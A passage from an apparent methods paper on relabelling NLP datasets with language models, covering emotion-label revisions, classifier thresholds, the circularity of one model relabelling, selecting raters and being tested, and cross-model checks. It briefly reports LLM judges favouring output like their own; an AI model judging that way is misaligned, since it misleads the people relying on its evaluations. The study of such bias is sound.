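| Training items revised | 10 of 2,763 | 31 of 43,410 | 21 of 21,761 |
| Mean change, in points | −0.69 | +0.23 | −0.14 |
| Standard deviation over three runs | 2.16 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 95% interval for the mean change | −6.0 to +4.7 | −0.1 to +0.5 | −1.5 to +1.2 |

The revision changed fewer than four training items in a thousand in every dataset, so even perfect corrections might have had no visible effect. On BRIGHTER, ten revised items could hardly have moved the score by several points, and the variation there is mostly training noise. If the unchanged test labels contain the same kinds of mistake as the old training labels, learning the corrections would also lower a classifier's score. Öhman and Koufakou call the experiment a pilot and say that it doesn't establish that the original labels were correct. The two studies don't contradict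 each other, because one revised 29% of its ratings and the other a tiny fraction of its labels.

The rest of the emotion study shows how new labels could produce better classifiers even if they were no more accurate than the old labels. On the same 2,765 texts, a classifier trained on BRIGHTER found fear in 70.8% and one trained on GoEmotions found it in 7.6%. Yet the two classifiers ranked the texts from least to most fearful in nearly the same order (correlation 0.90). Much of the gap came from how common fear was in each set of training labels. Resetting the cut-off at which a classifier trained on XED reports an emotion raised its F1 on BRIGHTER from 0.023 to 0.562.

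A relabelling that makes an emotion more common can therefore raise scores on another dataset where that emotion is also common, as may have happened with GPT-4o's labels for *Friends*. To test for this, a team can make a third set of labels by changing the same number of turns from each emotion to each other emotion, but choosing the turns at random. If a classifier trained on that set improves just as much, the improvement came from the new proportions of emotions.

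### When one model relabels, picks the raters and takes the test

Suppose a model relabels 100 turns of Tom's benchmark by what the speakers seem to feel, the misreading described earlier, and gets 20 of them wrong. The team then tests some raters and keeps those who agree with the model at least 90% of the time. It drops any rater who follows the rule perfectly, because they agree with the model on only 80% of the turns, and keeps those who share the model's misreading. The remaining raters approve all 100 labels. When the team tests the same model on the benchmark, it scores 100%, even though 20 of the labels are still wrong.

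Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Features*, came close to carrying out the middle step. Their corpus links phrases in car adverts to the manufacturer's list of features for that car. After people had made the links, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash repeated the task on all 5,440 records, and the team compared each of 44 annotator identities with the model. The team had decided in advance to flag an annotator only for agreeing poorly with both the model and other people. Few records had two human annotators, and the team flagged nobody.

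The team then removed two identities solely because they agreed poorly with the model. One had a kappa of 0.03 over 6 records and the other 0.23 over 24. Gemini's labels replaced theirs on all 30 records. This was bound to raise kappa between the human labels and the model, which went from 0.687 to 0.693. Agreement between people did not change.

Here the decision to remove the records was probably right, because the team read every affected record and found that both annotators had misunderstood the task. The word "Alarm", for example, was linked to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The replaced records are also only 0.6% of the total. The kappa alone would not have justified the removal, because a kappa from six records means very little. A team that investigates only annotators who disagree with the model will also never find those who share its mistakes.

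Ventirozos and colleagues avoided circularity because the models they trained and tested weren't Gemini models. They had two models from other companies, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, check 1,445 of Gemini's links. Claude rejected 1.5% and GPT rejected 2.3%. This suggests that the links are mostly sound, but the check didn't cover links that Gemini had missed.

### What breaks the circle

A checker from another company helps only somewhat, because models share many errors, as the nine judges described earlier did. Models may also favour answers like their own. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published claims on 20 newer models and found that judges' preference for their own output was one of only three effects that had grown stronger.

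The preference doesn't appear everywhere. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) used three models to mark short answers and looked for cases where one judge accepted an answer that the other two rejected. By this measure, the judges were not meaningfully more lenient towards models from their own provider. They agreed on more than 92% of these answers, so there was little room for favouritism, and less than there is with emotion labels.

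A similar comparison works for a relabelled benchmark. If Gemini wrote the new labels, the team can report the score gains of Gemini models and of other models of similar ability. A much larger gain for Gemini models would suggest that the labels had moved towards Gemini's tendencies. Equal gains wouldn't prove that the labels are right, since all the models might share those tendencies.

Evidence that labels improved must eventually come from outside the models. For logic, a solver can provide it, and for code, running the program can. For dialogue, it has to come from human raters, and the team must choose them without using the model's labels. Raters can qualify on control turns, which should include some where the model is known to be wrong. If the team later excludes a rater, it should also publish the result with that rater's votes included.
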